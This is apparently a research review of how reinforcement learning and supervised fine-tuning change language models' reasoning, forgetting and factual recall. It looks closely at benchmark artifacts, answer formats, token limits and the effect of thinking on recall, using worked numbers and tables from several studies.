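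CodeContests, a set of 377 programming problems in this study, is more informative because a model can't pass its tests with a one-in-four guess. After RL on mathematics and code, Qwen's pass@1 rose from 19.7% to 31.6%. With 1,024 attempts at each problem, the trained model solved 12 problems that the base model didn't, but failed on 22 that the base model solved. Most of the gain in pass@1 must therefore have come from greater consistency on problems that both models could solve.

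Some of the losses were drastic. One problem asks for the sum of the differences between all pairs in a list of up to 100,000 numbers. The base model solved it in 375 of 1,024 attempts, in at least one case by sorting the list first, which makes the calculation fast. After training, all 1,024 programs were too slow. The strategy theory describes this case well, since training replaced a method the model had used regularly with one that suited the training problems better.

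The gains are harder to interpret. On a problem about switching on lamps, the base model failed all 1,024 attempts and the trained model succeeded 74 times. The base model's true success rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, so RL may have made a method it already had at least 25 times as common. RL may also have produced a new method. Cheng and colleagues prove that reweighting alone can widen the range of problems a model solves within a fixed number of attempts, so a rise in pass@1,024 does not by itself show that RL created a new ability.

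## Lost ability or a changed way of answering

In the experiment by Huan and colleagues, SFT on mathematics lowered Qwen3-14B-Base's HaluEval score from 35.7% to 2.3%. HaluEval requires a Yes or No answer on whether a text contains fabricated content, so random guessing would score about 50%, and forgetting alone can't explain a score of 2.3%. The most likely explanation is that most responses contained no answer the grading program could read.

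The base model also scored below chance before training, so it probably had some of the same trouble. If training teaches a base model to state its answer in the expected form, its score rises, which looks like transfer. Poor elicitation can therefore inflate gains as well as losses.

### A few low scores drive the index

The Transferability Index is a ratio of relative gains, each of which is the change in score divided by the starting score. One test with a low starting score can therefore outweigh all the others. The size of this effect is visible in the non-reasoning scores of the RL model that Huan and colleagues trained.

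| Test | Before | After RL | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | 10.0% | 28.2% | +182% |
| MC-TACO | 67.7% | 74.0% | +9% |
| IFEval | 69.2% | 70.0% | +1% |
| HaluEval | 35.7% | 40.7% | +14% |

CoQA accounts for 88% of the gain behind the published index of +29.3. The other three tests average 8.2%, and the index falls to +4.6 without CoQA.

CoQA's prompts include the passage being asked about, so the test needs few stored facts. Its usual score, F1, measures the word overlap between the response and a reference answer. If the reference is one word and the response is a ten-word sentence containing it, precision is 1/10, recall is 1 and F1 is only 0.18. A base model that understands the passage but keeps writing can easily score 10%. Cheng and colleagues saw an even larger jump on CoQA after RL on mathematics, from 11.8% to 53.6%. The training seems more likely to have taught the model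 to answer and stop than to have taught it to read, though neither study tested this.

ACPBench, the planning test, dominates the "other reasoning" group in the same way. Its score rose from 10.7% to 65.4% after RL, which accounts for 87% of the group's relative gain. The paper reports an index of 79.6 for RL and 68.6 for SFT, but its own table of scores gives 84 and 86. Without ACPBench, that near tie becomes a clear lead for RL, with an index of 15 compared with just below zero for SFT.

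A small gain on mathematics distorts the index in the opposite direction. Huan and colleagues also trained a model by SFT on solutions that the teacher wrote with thinking off. Its average relative gain on mathematics was only 18%, compared with 157% for the SFT model trained on solutions with thinking. Dividing by this small gain gives an index of +741.5 for other reasoning and −250.2 for non-reasoning. The non-reasoning index is about six times as negative as the −41.2 of the model trained with thinking, even though the non-reasoning scores fell by less, 45% on average against 65%. Without one test, ACPBench, the +741.5 for other reasoning becomes −25.

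### The same weights with thinking on and off

Huan and colleagues also tested the released Qwen3-14B, which Alibaba had already trained to follow instructions and which has a thinking setting. Both columns below use the same weights, so what the model stores is the same in both.

| Test | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 27.3% | 79.0% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 50.8% | 65.0% |
| CoQA | 44.1% | 2.6% |
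| MC-TACO | 74.9% | 66.1% |
| IFEval | 90.5% | 42.9% |
| HaluEval | 70.7% | 5.5% |

If we treat thinking off as "before training" and thinking on as "after training", the non-reasoning index is −57. That is lower than the index of six of the nine SFT models in the paper's audit, even though no training took place. Much of what the audit counts as damage from SFT could therefore come from models that now think before they answer, in a test that expects a short reply.

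One prompt asked for a resignation email and told the model to repeat the request word for word before writing anything else. The RL model repeated the request and then wrote the email. The SFT model began with remarks about what it had to do, which breaks the instruction if the grader reads them. It then went back and forth about the order of the parts for more than 3,000 tokens and never wrote the email. A grader that ignored the deliberation would not have penalized the opening remarks, but the email would still have been missing, so scoring explains only part of this failure.

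### One base model in three laboratories

All three groups that trained Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics used some of the same tests, and their scores disagree in revealing places. (The table leaves out the RL run by Ren and colleagues, and their SFT figures are for eight epochs.)

| Test | Study | Before | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACPBench | Huan and colleagues | 10.7% | 68.6% | 65.4% |
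| | Cheng and colleagues | 54.3% | 61.8% | 66.1% |
| HaluEval | Huan and colleagues | 35.7% | 2.3% | 40.7% |
| | Cheng and colleagues | 35.8% | 0.0% | 29.1% |
| | Ren and colleagues | 54.7% | 72.8% | – |
| IFEval | Huan and colleagues | 69.2% | 42.3% | 70.0% |
| | Cheng and colleagues | 66.2% | 22.0% | 59.6% |
| | Ren and colleagues | 64.2% | 68.9% | – |

On ACPBench, the two groups' scores for the RL model are within a point of each other, but their scores for the base model differ by 44 points, even though both tested the same weights. The measured gain is therefore 55 points in one study and 12 in the other. The lower base-model score, 10.7%, is worse than guessing would achieve on any multiple-choice test with a handful of options, so it probably reflects answers in the wrong form. Cheng and colleagues put the questions into the model's own chat format, which may have helped, but no one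 has compared the two set-ups directly. Replacing 10.7% with the higher score, 54.3%, in the index calculation lowers the RL model's "other reasoning" index from 84 to 14.

HaluEval scores after SFT range from 0.0% to 72.8%. Training length could be one reason, since Ren and colleagues trained for much longer than Cheng and colleagues. But Ren and colleagues' model scored 75.2% after a single pass over their 20,000 examples in small batches. That run still made over five times as many updates as Cheng and colleagues' SFT run, so the number of updates might matter even if the number of epochs doesn't.

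A second possible explanation is whether the grader reads the thinking part. Ren and colleagues removed everything before the end of the thinking part when they scored IFEval and several other tests, though they don't list HaluEval among them. This can't explain the whole gap either. The model that Huan and colleagues trained on solutions without thinking scored 3.3% on HaluEval, whereas Ren and colleagues got 70.9% from a model trained on write-ups alone. Neither model had learned to write a thinking part that a grader could remove. Both groups used the same public testing software for HaluEval, yet their scores for the untrained base model differ by 19 points. By elimination, the rest of the gap may come from the wording of the prompt and the way the program extracts a Yes or No, but this is a guess.

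The three groups' base scores on IFEval are within five points of one another, and all three used the same strict scoring, so the tests seem comparable. Ren and colleagues removed the thinking part and found a loss of about 10 points after one epoch. The other two groups found losses of 27 and 44 points after one and a half epochs. Those losses may include a penalty for visible deliberation as well as a real, perhaps temporary, decline in following instructions.

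RL raised IFEval and HaluEval scores in one study and lowered both in the other, although the baselines were nearly equal. The 0.8-point rise on IFEval is within the noise for a test of 541 prompts, but the 6.6-point fall is harder to explain by chance. The two runs also had very different results on AIME, so the tests may not be the cause of the disagreement.

A model can also lose points by misjudging an item while answering in the required form. Cheng and colleagues describe a HaluEval item about which of two magazines started first, *Arthur's Magazine* or *First for Women*. The candidate answer was *First for Women*, which was wrong, and the background text dated *Arthur's Magazine* to the 1840s. The base model replied "Yes", meaning that the answer contained an error, and the RL model replied "No". Both replies had the required form, so the RL model misjudged the item. One example can't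 show how common such errors are, and because both HaluEval averages are well below 50%, the test is weak evidence about either model's judgement.

### Token limits

Tests also limit how much a model can write. Cheng and colleagues allowed 32,768 tokens on GPQA-Diamond, HaluEval, CoQA and ACPBench, but only 4,096 on ToolUse, the science question set Science, and their two safety tests. The lower limit is generous for a base model, but the model that Ren and colleagues trained by SFT still averaged 9,000 tokens per GPQA response after eight epochs. A model that writes such long responses would often reach the 4,096-token limit before giving an answer.

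The scores fit this explanation. SFT lowered Qwen's score on Science from 42.2% to 0.0% and Gemma's from 36.7% to 0.0%. The same Qwen model gained 14 points on GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions and allows eight times as many tokens. A model is unlikely to have forgotten all the science in one test while improving on the other. The RL model's score on Science rose by 4 points under the 4,096-token limit, so it evidently had enough room to answer. Still, the explanation is inferred from response lengths in another study, and a count of unfinished responses would settle it. The limit can't explain the 0.0% on HaluEval, where the models had 32,768 tokens, unless they were stuck in loops.

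### Counting lost and gained answers one by one

*Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) compares models question by question, because an average score can hide forgetting. It defines forgetting (F) as the share of questions a model answers correctly before a training step and wrongly after it, and backward transfer (BT) as the share that goes from wrong to right. The change in accuracy is BT − F.

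Guessing produces both kinds of change without any learning. Two coins that "answer" the same Yes-or-No questions will show 25% forgetting. To correct for this, Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among k options. With accuracy a, a share 1 − a of its answers are wrong guesses, and for every k − 1 wrong guesses there should be one lucky one:

share right by luck = (1 − a) / (k − 1)

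The forgetting expected from chance is the share right by luck before training multiplied by the error rate after it. The backward transfer expected from chance is the error rate before training multiplied by the share right by luck after it. Written out, the two are equal:

F(chance) = BT(chance) = (1 − a before) × (1 − a after) / (k − 1)

The adjusted measures subtract this amount from F and BT and set any negative result to zero. The method needs only the item-by-item results, the two accuracies and the number of options.

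Suppose accuracy on four-option questions falls from 80% to 70% and no question goes from wrong to right. Raw forgetting is then 10%. Before training, 0.20/3, or 6.7%, of the answers were right by luck. The error rate after training is 30%, so chance accounts for 6.7% × 0.30, or 2 percentage points, of the forgetting, which leaves 8%. The paper gives about 6% for the same fall, which doesn't follow from its formula if no question improves.

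If the model guesses, the assumption that no question improves is probably false. Under the know-or-guess model, 80% accuracy means that the model knows 73.3% of the answers, and 70% means it knows 60%. Even if training erased those 13.3 percentage points and taught nothing, the model would probably guess correctly on some questions it had missed before.

- The model guesses both times on the 26.7% it never knew. On 5% of the test it is right before and wrong after, and on another 5% the reverse.
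- Of the 13.3% it forgot, it guesses a quarter correctly, so 10% turn from right to wrong.

Raw forgetting is then 15% and raw backward transfer 5%. Subtracting 2 points from each gives 13% forgetting, which is close to the truth, but it also gives 3% backward transfer even though the model learned nothing. The correction is too small because it uses the average error rate of 30% even for questions where the model guesses and is wrong 75% of the time. Small adjusted gains may therefore not be real.

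Harmon and colleagues applied the measure to almost 30 pairs of models on 12 public benchmarks, which they divided into nearly 100 subject areas and then into nine groups. They gave base models a few example questions to teach the answer format, which should reduce the kind of problem seen with ACPBench. When base models were trained into reasoning models, they found large gains in mathematics and logic. Forgetting was generally low, but moderate for knowledge and large for culture. They saw little difference between SFT and RL.

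Ordinary instruction tuning also caused its worst forgetting in culture and knowledge, so these losses are not specific to reasoning training. On the same base models, both kinds of training caused similar forgetting, but reasoning training brought larger gains. Harmon and colleagues conclude that much of the gain over base models reflects better instruction following. They also warn that their adjusted measure of forgetting can include knowledge that the model still has but that testing failed to elicit.

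The individual responses they inspected support the warning. Some code-trained reasoning models gave a number when the prompt asked for the letter of the option containing it, and others put the answer inside a Python program. The forgetting they measured in such models depended heavily on how the grader extracted answers.

The s1.1 models, which are instruction-tuned Qwen models further trained on a small set of reasoning traces, appear in both this study and the audit by Huan and colleagues. Harmon and colleagues found minimal forgetting in them. In the audit, the smallest s1.1 model had the worst non-reasoning index of all, −166, and its HaluEval score fell from 64.6% to 14.3%. Both results may be right because the tests differ, but a score that far below guessing is poor evidence that a model has lost knowledge.

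### A loss that reversed under another answer format

In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) trained models from Alibaba, OpenAI and NVIDIA to write their reasoning in Greek. All twelve fine-tuned models they compared scored lower on commonsense questions, a loss they put at 3.0 points. When they asked the same 300 questions again and required a single letter as the answer, the loss became a gain of 1.7 points.

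On 300 questions, these differences amount to about nine and five answers, so the second result is better evidence of no loss than of a gain. The twelve losses out of twelve are weaker evidence than they seem, because the models share a few base models and are therefore compared against only a few baseline scores. The letter-only prompt simplified grading, but it also removed the long written reasoning. In the longer format, the models may have stated good answers badly or reasoned their way from good answers to bad ones. In either case, they had not lost the knowledge the questions require.

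A short answer format can itself lower scores on some tests. On three-way logic questions, the letter-only prompt reduced a base model's score to 29.6%, below the 33% expected from guessing, because the model could no longer work through the problem.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos also recorded how often a response lacked the answer line that the prompt requested. On mathematics, their trained Qwen model omitted the line in 18% of its responses and scored 83.3%, against 92.9% for its base model. Among responses that included the line, the trained model scored 95.8% and the base model 96.0%. On commonsense questions, the same restriction narrowed the gap from 6.6 points to 4. These comparisons overstate the trained model's accuracy if it tends to omit the line on harder questions, so they can't rule out a loss of ability.

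The team's own testing errors produced other false results. One scorer treated the last option mentioned in a response as the answer, which penalised models that gave the right answer and then explained why the others were wrong. This created an apparent advantage of 29.8 points. A default setting also turned thinking off without warning, and the team spent four hours measuring the wrong condition.

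Comparing single training runs can be misleading even when the test is sound. When Kirouane and Petrocheilos repeated one run three times, changing only the random seed, the average scores were 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%, and 10%, 41% and 3% of responses lacked the answer line. Many of the differences between laboratories described above are no larger than this variation between seeds, though Ren and colleagues found their own results fairly stable across three seeds.

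### Telling erased knowledge from knowledge a test no longer reaches

The easiest check uses existing responses. Researchers can count how many hit the length limit or contain no readable answer, and compare the score with that expected from random guessing. They can then grade only the final answers and rerun unfinished responses with a higher limit. If this recovers the lost points, the training changed how the model answers or how much it writes before answering.

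Researchers can next take the questions that the model answered correctly before training but incorrectly after it, and ask them in another way. They can include examples of the format in the prompt, ask for a single letter, or compare the probabilities the model assigns to the options without having it write an answer. They can also ask each question several times, because the model may still answer correctly on some attempts. They need to do the same with the base model, since sampling alone will make it miss some questions in one run that it answered correctly in another.

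A model can fail to use an ability even when told to, yet still use it on a different kind of question. After training on Greek reasoning alone, one model from Kirouane and Petrocheilos never reasoned in English on 1,000 Greek questions, even when the prompt told it to. On English questions, it reasoned in English 99% of the time.

Brief extra training in the answer format is a stronger test, provided the examples don't contain the missing facts. Kirouane and Petrocheilos briefly trained their OpenAI-based model this way, which cut the share of commonsense responses without the answer line from 83.5% to 25.7%. Accuracy barely changed, from 53.7% to 53.3%, and stayed about ten points below the base model's 63.2%. Missing answer lines therefore don't explain the deficit. It may point towards a real loss, though the model may still know the answers and reason badly about them.

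These checks are better at proving that knowledge survived than that it is gone, because a model that fails to give an answer may still know it and only need a prompt no one has found. Recovering the answer more often than guessing would shows that the model had the knowledge all along. The evidence for erasure is much stronger if the model could complete the fact before training, in a passage like the one it learned it from, and no longer can.

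## Recalling stored facts

Calderon and colleagues built a benchmark called WikiProfile to test separately whether a model stores a fact and whether it can recall it. It contains 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, with ten questions for each. One fact concerns Love and Money, a Scottish band that three former members of Friends Again started in 1985 with the bassist Bobby Paterson. Calderon and colleagues used WikiProfile to compare finished models and did not measure any model before and after training.

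- Two questions test encoding. In one, the model reads the opening of the band's Wikipedia article up to the words "along with bassist" and has to continue. In the other, it reads the same opening and then a question asking for the bassist's name.
- Four questions test recall without the passage. Two forward questions ask who the bassist was, and two reverse questions ask which band Paterson formed with the three musicians. In each direction, one question stays close to the article's wording and the other is conversational.
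- Four more questions repeat the recall questions with four answer options.

Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro wrote the questions from a sample of 10,000 Wikipedia pages. The researchers had it pick details that a reader couldn't guess from the preceding text, and they used Google Search to discard facts whose questions had more than one right answer.

Each model answered every question eight times. One pass out of two counts as encoding and four out of four as knowing, with a pass set at more than half right. Calderon and colleagues ran the recall questions with thinking on and off, which gives five profiles:

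- **Encoding failure:** the fact is neither encoded nor known.
- **Recall failure:** the fact is encoded but not known, even with thinking on.
- **Direct recall:** the fact is encoded and known with thinking off.
- **Recall with thinking:** the fact is encoded but known only with thinking on.
- **Inference without encoding:** the fact is not encoded but is known with thinking on. The model may have derived or guessed it, or the encoding questions may have missed it.

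| Model | Encoding failure | Recall failure | Direct recall | Recall with thinking | Inference without encoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 1.6% | 10.9% | 72.2% | 14.9% | 0.3% |
| GPT-5 | 4.0% | 12.2% | 61.6% | 21.5% | 0.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.8% | 17.6% | 56.6% | 17.9% | 1.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.1% | 19.6% | 65.7% | 10.3% | 0.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.1% | 31.6% | 36.2% | 8.6% | 0.5% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 85.2% | 13.0% | 0.9% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

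Gemini-3-Pro and GPT-5 encoded 98% and 95% of the facts. With thinking off, they failed to recall 26% and 34% of all the facts despite having encoded them. Thinking recovered more than half of these. Across the models trained to think, thinking recovered 40–65% of the encoded facts that the model couldn't recall directly, but only 5–15% of the facts it had not encoded, or up to 20% by another count in the same paper. This is the main evidence that thinking helps a model recall facts it already stores, since deriving an answer from other facts should not depend so heavily on whether the model had stored the answer itself.

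That comparison is weaker for the strongest models, because there are few facts they do not encode. Gemini-3-Pro has about 40 such facts, and thinking recovered about six of them. Those 40 are also likely to be unusually obscure, so the model may lack the related facts it would need to infer them.

Larger models in the Gemma family encoded far more facts, but they also had more recall failures. Obscure facts were the hardest to recall. Gemini-3-Pro encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most visited fifth of pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited fifth. With thinking off, it recalled 84.6% of the encoded popular facts but only 63.3% of the encoded obscure ones. Thinking raised recall by 20.1 points for the obscure facts and 11.3 points for the popular ones.

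### How much of the gap comes from the definition

The rules for passing make encoding look easier than recall. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of passing any one question, independently of the others. It passes at least one of two encoding questions 99% of the time but all four recall questions only 66% of the time, a gap of 33 points even though every question is equally hard. Real questions about one fact are not independent, so the effect should be smaller in practice, but it still matters. GPT-5 failed at least one of the four recall questions for about 35% of the facts it encoded, but it failed a forward question for only 17%. Someone who asked only forward questions, such as who the bassist was, would see about half as many failures.

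The encoding questions also test only one direction. The passage leads from the band to the bassist, so a model could complete it without having stored a link from the bassist to the band. Calderon and colleagues address this with the multiple-choice questions. GPT-5 passed the reverse questions for 74% of encoded facts and the forward ones for 83%, but when the questions came with answer options, the reverse ones were no harder for any of the 13 models. The researchers conclude that the models store the link both ways and have trouble producing the answer. Alternatively, a model may be able to pick the right band out of four from an association too weak to count as knowing the fact.

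A passage can also help a model guess, since the median passage has 100 words, which may narrow the possibilities a good deal. The smallest Gemma model passed the encoding test for only 14% of the facts, so a weak model can't guess the answer from most passages, but a stronger model would guess better. Testing models on passages about events after their training data ends would show how much guessing contributes.

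The definition assumes that a model stores each fact once, and that different questions either reach it or miss it. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) challenges this assumption with experiments that disable parts of a model. The paper finds that models store the same fact separately for different kinds of task. A model could then have a copy of a fact that it uses to complete sentences but no copy that it can use to answer questions. In that case, some of what WikiProfile counts as recall failure would be storage failure.

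Even so, another method gives good evidence that models store things they fail to produce. *Knowing Without Naming* (2026) took words that models had failed to name in 21 attempts and gave the models the first unit of each word. This cue raised the share of English words they produced by 50 percentage points, compared with trying again without it, and the share of Chinese words by 30 points. The cue did more than make any word with that beginning more likely. The models almost never produced an invented word when cued with its first unit, and they produced the right word at least twice as often as a wrong English word cued in the same way. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) uses a similar design for facts, comparing the correct first token of an answer with wrong first tokens that were equally probable beforehand.

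WikiProfile doesn't include a repeated attempt, which would be a useful control. A model that gets a fact right about half the time can fail with thinking off and then pass with thinking on by luck. A second run with thinking off would also "recover" some facts. The profiles also count facts gained through thinking without subtracting facts lost.

Luck can't explain all of the gain, however. In most of the models trained to think, thinking also increased the share of questions they answered correctly nearly every time. The Gemma models wrote out steps only because the prompt told them to, and doing so raised their chance of giving at least one right answer but made them less consistent. Dedicated training may therefore matter for recall, though Calderon and colleagues call this evidence suggestive because the model families differ in many other ways.

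### Thinking on and off in the same model

*Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) tested whether thinking brings up answers that a model would otherwise almost never give. The study used Gemini-2.5-Flash, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Qwen3-32B. Each has a thinking setting, so the stored facts are the same with and without thinking. The questions came from SimpleQA-Verified, a corrected selection of 1,000 SimpleQA questions, and from EntityQuestions, which fills simple templates with names. The researchers sampled up to 100 answers to each question.

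Pass@k was higher with thinking on than off at every number of samples, for all three models and both sets of questions, and the gap often widened as the number of samples grew. If thinking only made likely answers more likely, the gap should have shrunk toward zero. For Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA-Verified, thinking nearly doubled pass@k at some values of k.

Guessing could explain part of this. If a question asks for a year, a model that names a different plausible year each time will eventually hit the right one, so more varied guesses raise pass@100 without better recall. The researchers reduced this problem by choosing EntityQuestions templates with many possible answers.

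To compare whole curves, they computed a weighted average of the relative gain at each k from 1 to 100:

Ω = Σ (k × relative gain in pass@k) / Σ k

Three quarters of the weight falls on values of k above 50, so Ω mostly measures whether a model ever produces a correct answer. By this measure, weaker models benefited more from thinking. Thinking did not help more on questions that need several steps than on simple ones, which is odd if it works by breaking a problem into parts. However, about 90% of SimpleQA-Verified questions need only one step, so the estimate for multi-step questions is imprecise.

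### Filler text and related facts

Writing reasoning steps gives a model more tokens over which to compute, regardless of their content. To measure this effect alone, Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini-2.5-Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length, then had the model write an answer.

| Gemini-2.5-Flash, average accuracy of one answer | SimpleQA-Verified | EntityQuestions |
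|---|---|---|
| Thinking off | 20.6% | 45.7% |
| Filler instead of reasoning | 26.2% | 55.4% |
| Ordinary thinking | 27.9% | 56.9% |

On these figures, meaningless text gives about three quarters of the benefit of thinking on SimpleQA-Verified and more than four fifths on EntityQuestions. The paper attributes most of the benefit to the content of the reasoning, but bases this on pass@k over many samples. The content seems to matter much less for a single answer.

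The filler condition also switches the model into its thinking mode, which might help by itself if the model practised more in that mode. To control for this, the researchers tested a filler with "Let me think." written only once. The longer filler did better, so the extra computation does contribute. For example, when asked what year the National Inventors Hall of Fame inducted Mary Engle Pennington, the model wrongly answered 2019 with thinking off. It correctly answered 2018 with thinking on, although its reasoning only restated the question and planned a web search it could not run. It also answered 2018 with the long filler, but gave a wrong answer with the single sentence.

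More filler helps only up to a point. On SimpleQA-Verified, Ω rose, with some fluctuation, until the input was about 2,048 tokens long, and then fell at 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384. This test used only one model, so the turning point may be different for others.

To test whether the content matters too, they had a language model list the facts in each reasoning trace. It removed anything that only repeated the question, and any statement that linked the question to the correct answer or to the answer the reasoning model eventually gave. They then gave the remaining facts to Gemini-2.5-Flash with thinking off. Its pass@k was much higher with these facts than with filler of similar length. It was higher still when thinking was on and the facts replaced the reasoning, which on EntityQuestions matched ordinary thinking with far fewer tokens.

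One question asked for the tenth king of Nepal. With thinking off, the model wrongly answered "Jitari Malla". With thinking on, it listed the kings in order and correctly named Birendra Bir Bikram Shah Dev. With thinking off again, the model still named Birendra when given this list without the statement about the tenth king. When given filler of the same length instead, it named the seventh king.

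This resembles the encoding test in WikiProfile. A list of the first nine kings is close to the text in which the model probably learned the tenth, so by writing the list, the model gives itself a passage to complete. The list also helps the model count, so the example doesn't involve recall alone. The filter removes only statements that link the answer to the question, so the answer's name can still appear elsewhere in the list, and in some cases that may be what helps.

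### The cost of a false intermediate fact

A model that recalls related facts can also recall false ones. Gekhman and colleagues used a model with web search to check the facts in 100 reasoning traces per question. They left out traces that contained no facts or that the checker could not verify. On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4% of the traces with only true facts ended in a correct answer, compared with 26.4% of those with at least one false fact. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

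Hard questions could explain much of this difference, since a model that knows little about a subject will get both the related facts and the answer wrong. The researchers therefore compared traces for the same question, using only questions with at least ten traces that contained false facts and ten that contained only true ones. They plotted the success rate of the first group against that of the second and fitted a line. If false facts had no effect and both rates were exact, the slope would be 1. The slopes were 0.84 and 0.86, so the difference shrank but did not disappear.

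The slope may still exaggerate the remaining effect. A success rate based on ten traces is imprecise, and random error in the rate on the horizontal axis flattens a fitted line even when there is no effect. The average difference within questions would be easier to interpret. The comparison also does not show that the false fact caused the wrong answer, because an earlier mistake in the same trace may have caused both. Inserting false facts into otherwise sound reasoning would test this directly.

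The facts in a reasoning trace help predict whether its answer is right. In a simulation that used web search to check the facts, keeping only traces that contained facts, all of them true, raised accuracy on SimpleQA-Verified from 27.9% to 31.3%. A model working from memory could not filter traces this way.

Thinking can also make an answer less complete. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tested whether models report every documented account when sources disagree about a fact. Thinking raised the rate of complete answers by 14 points for GPT-5.6-Sol and 13 for GPT-OSS-120B. In some cases, though, a model gave both accounts with thinking off, but with thinking on, it treated one as the consensus in its reasoning and left the other out of its answer.

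### Training models to recall

Even if thinking helps recall, models trained to think about mathematics may not think well about facts. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, first tested this by adding "think step-by-step" to the prompts of four reasoning models. This raised scores on two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and Natural Questions, by 0.8 points on average. On mathematics, it slightly lowered the scores of the three open-weight models. They conclude that, by default, reasoning models do not recall facts as well as they could. But the evidence for a contrast with mathematics is thin, because the gains are small and the fourth model, GPT-5.2, also improved on mathematics, by 1.2 points.

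The larger effect came from RL on TriviaQA questions. Ma and Hewitt trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, to write reasoning before each answer. An answer earned 1 point if it matched the reference exactly and half a point if it only contained the reference, with a small deduction for missing answer tags. This reward trained the model to be brief as well as correct. They scored the results in two ways. Exact match requires the model's answer to be the same as a reference answer, apart from details such as capital letters. For the looser measure, a second model extracts one answer from the response, and that answer counts as correct if it contains a reference answer.

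| Test | Exact match before | Exact match after | Looser measure before | Looser measure after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 36.5% | 63.6% | 60.1% | 70.0% |
| Natural Questions | 6.0% | 18.2% | 30.7% | 34.9% |
| HotpotQA | 7.5% | 17.0% | 25.5% | 27.6% |
| SimpleQA | 1.8% | 3.3% | 3.5% | 4.1% |

On HotpotQA, where many questions need two facts, exact match more than doubled while the looser measure rose by 2.1 points. Of the answers that were correct under the looser measure, 29% were also exact matches before training and 62% were afterwards. If that share had stayed at 29%, exact match would have risen by only about 0.6 points, so more than nine tenths of the 9.5-point gain comes from the change in the form of the answers.

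Recall improved on TriviaQA, where the looser measure rose by almost 10 points. When asked about Canada's first woman prime minister, the original model replied that Canada had never had one, while the trained model named Kim Campbell. The reasoning did not look consistently better. When asked who wrote *Plain Tales from the Hills*, the original model reasoned its way to "Abdul Hamid", while the trained model wrote "Rudyard Kipling" immediately. On SimpleQA, the gain on the looser measure was not statistically significant.

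After training only on trivia, the model also scored 3 points higher on mathematics. The gain disappeared when the prompt included "think step-by-step", so the training may have changed how the model approaches a question by default. Mathematics training could likewise raise a factual score by changing this default approach.

In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) had models answer immediately, without written reasoning. A larger model judged whether each answer meant the same as the reference, instead of requiring an exact match. They also removed every test question about a fact that appeared in the training questions. RL raised accuracy on Natural Questions from 30.2% to 46.4% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 22.8% to 36.9% for OLMo-2-7B and from 21.4% to 34.1% for Qwen2.5-7B. SFT on the same questions added less than 3 points to each model's accuracy.

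Training cannot have taught the models the answers to those test questions, so they must have become better at producing answers from what they already stored. Some of the gain could come from learning what sort of answer the questions call for, such as a full date or a surname. But training on one set of questions also raised scores on the other sets, except SimpleQA, so this is less likely to explain the whole gain.

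RL mostly turned correct answers that the original models gave rarely into ones they usually gave. The researchers sampled 128 answers from each original model to every Natural Questions item it had missed. RL corrected about half of the misses for which 9 to 16 of those samples were right, and 6–13% of those for which none was. With one or two samples, the trained models did as well as the originals did with 16 or 32, but the gap had narrowed considerably by 256 samples.

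Gekhman and colleagues found the opposite for thinking, whose advantage often grew with more samples. Thinking may therefore reach facts that RL on direct answers doesn't, although the two studies used different models and different maximum numbers of samples.

RL can only reinforce correct answers that a model sometimes produces. None of the three models gained even 1 point on SimpleQA, where they started at about 4–5%, and two got slightly worse. Yet the most useful training questions were those that a model had missed in all 128 samples. They made up about 18% of the data, and training on them alone produced 83% of the full dataset's gain on average. The models answered some of these questions correctly during the much larger number of attempts in training, and RL then made those correct answers more common.

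A third experiment separated the training facts from the test facts even more strictly. In *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs*, Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B on facts that it had probably never seen, because their question and answer never appeared together in a large body of text. They tested it on facts that were common in the same text but that the model had missed three times. The two sets covered different kinds of relation, so that a model trained on birthplaces, for example, would not be tested on birthplaces. RL raised the score from 0% to 10.1%, and SFT on the same facts raised it to 1.0%. The starting score is zero by selection, so the model might have got a few right on a fourth attempt without training, but SFT gained only one point on the same test.

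The two groups disagree about why RL works. Zhang and colleagues compared it with repeatedly sampling answers and fine-tuning on the correct ones, and found almost no difference as long as the samples came from the latest version of the model (10.1% against 9.6%). Yang and colleagues found that a similar procedure did much worse than RL (36.7% against 46.4% for Llama on Natural Questions). Both agree that a model gains more from its own fresh attempts than from imitating reference answers.

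### Recall before and after mathematics training

All of these experiments trained models on factual questions. The controlled studies of mathematics training hardly test its effect on recall. None of the twelve tests that Huan and colleagues used requires a model to recall a stored fact without a passage or answer options. In the runs by Cheng and colleagues, Qwen's score on HEAD-QA barely changed, but HEAD-QA is multiple choice, so it can miss a change in the ability to produce an answer.

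In another part of their work, Zhang and colleagues came closest to a direct comparison. They tested eight pairs of released models, each with an ordinary version and a reasoning version, on PopQA and MedConceptsQA. PopQA asks short questions about people, places and works, many of them obscure. MedConceptsQA asks which description belongs to a medical code. The researchers prompted each model to give only an answer, to explain its answer freely, or to work through related facts or levels of the code system before answering.

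| Test and model | Answer only | Free explanation | Guided steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA, DeepSeek-V3 | 43.0% | 50.5% | 56.9% |
| PopQA, DeepSeek-R1 | 51.3% | 55.7% | 56.9% |
| Medical codes, DeepSeek-V3 | 54.1% | 63.2% | 71.7% |
| Medical codes, DeepSeek-R1 | 77.8% | 79.0% | 79.2% |
| Medical codes, DeepSeek-V3.1, ordinary | 52.6% | 59.5% | 78.5% |
| Medical codes, DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning | 79.4% | 80.5% | 77.4% |

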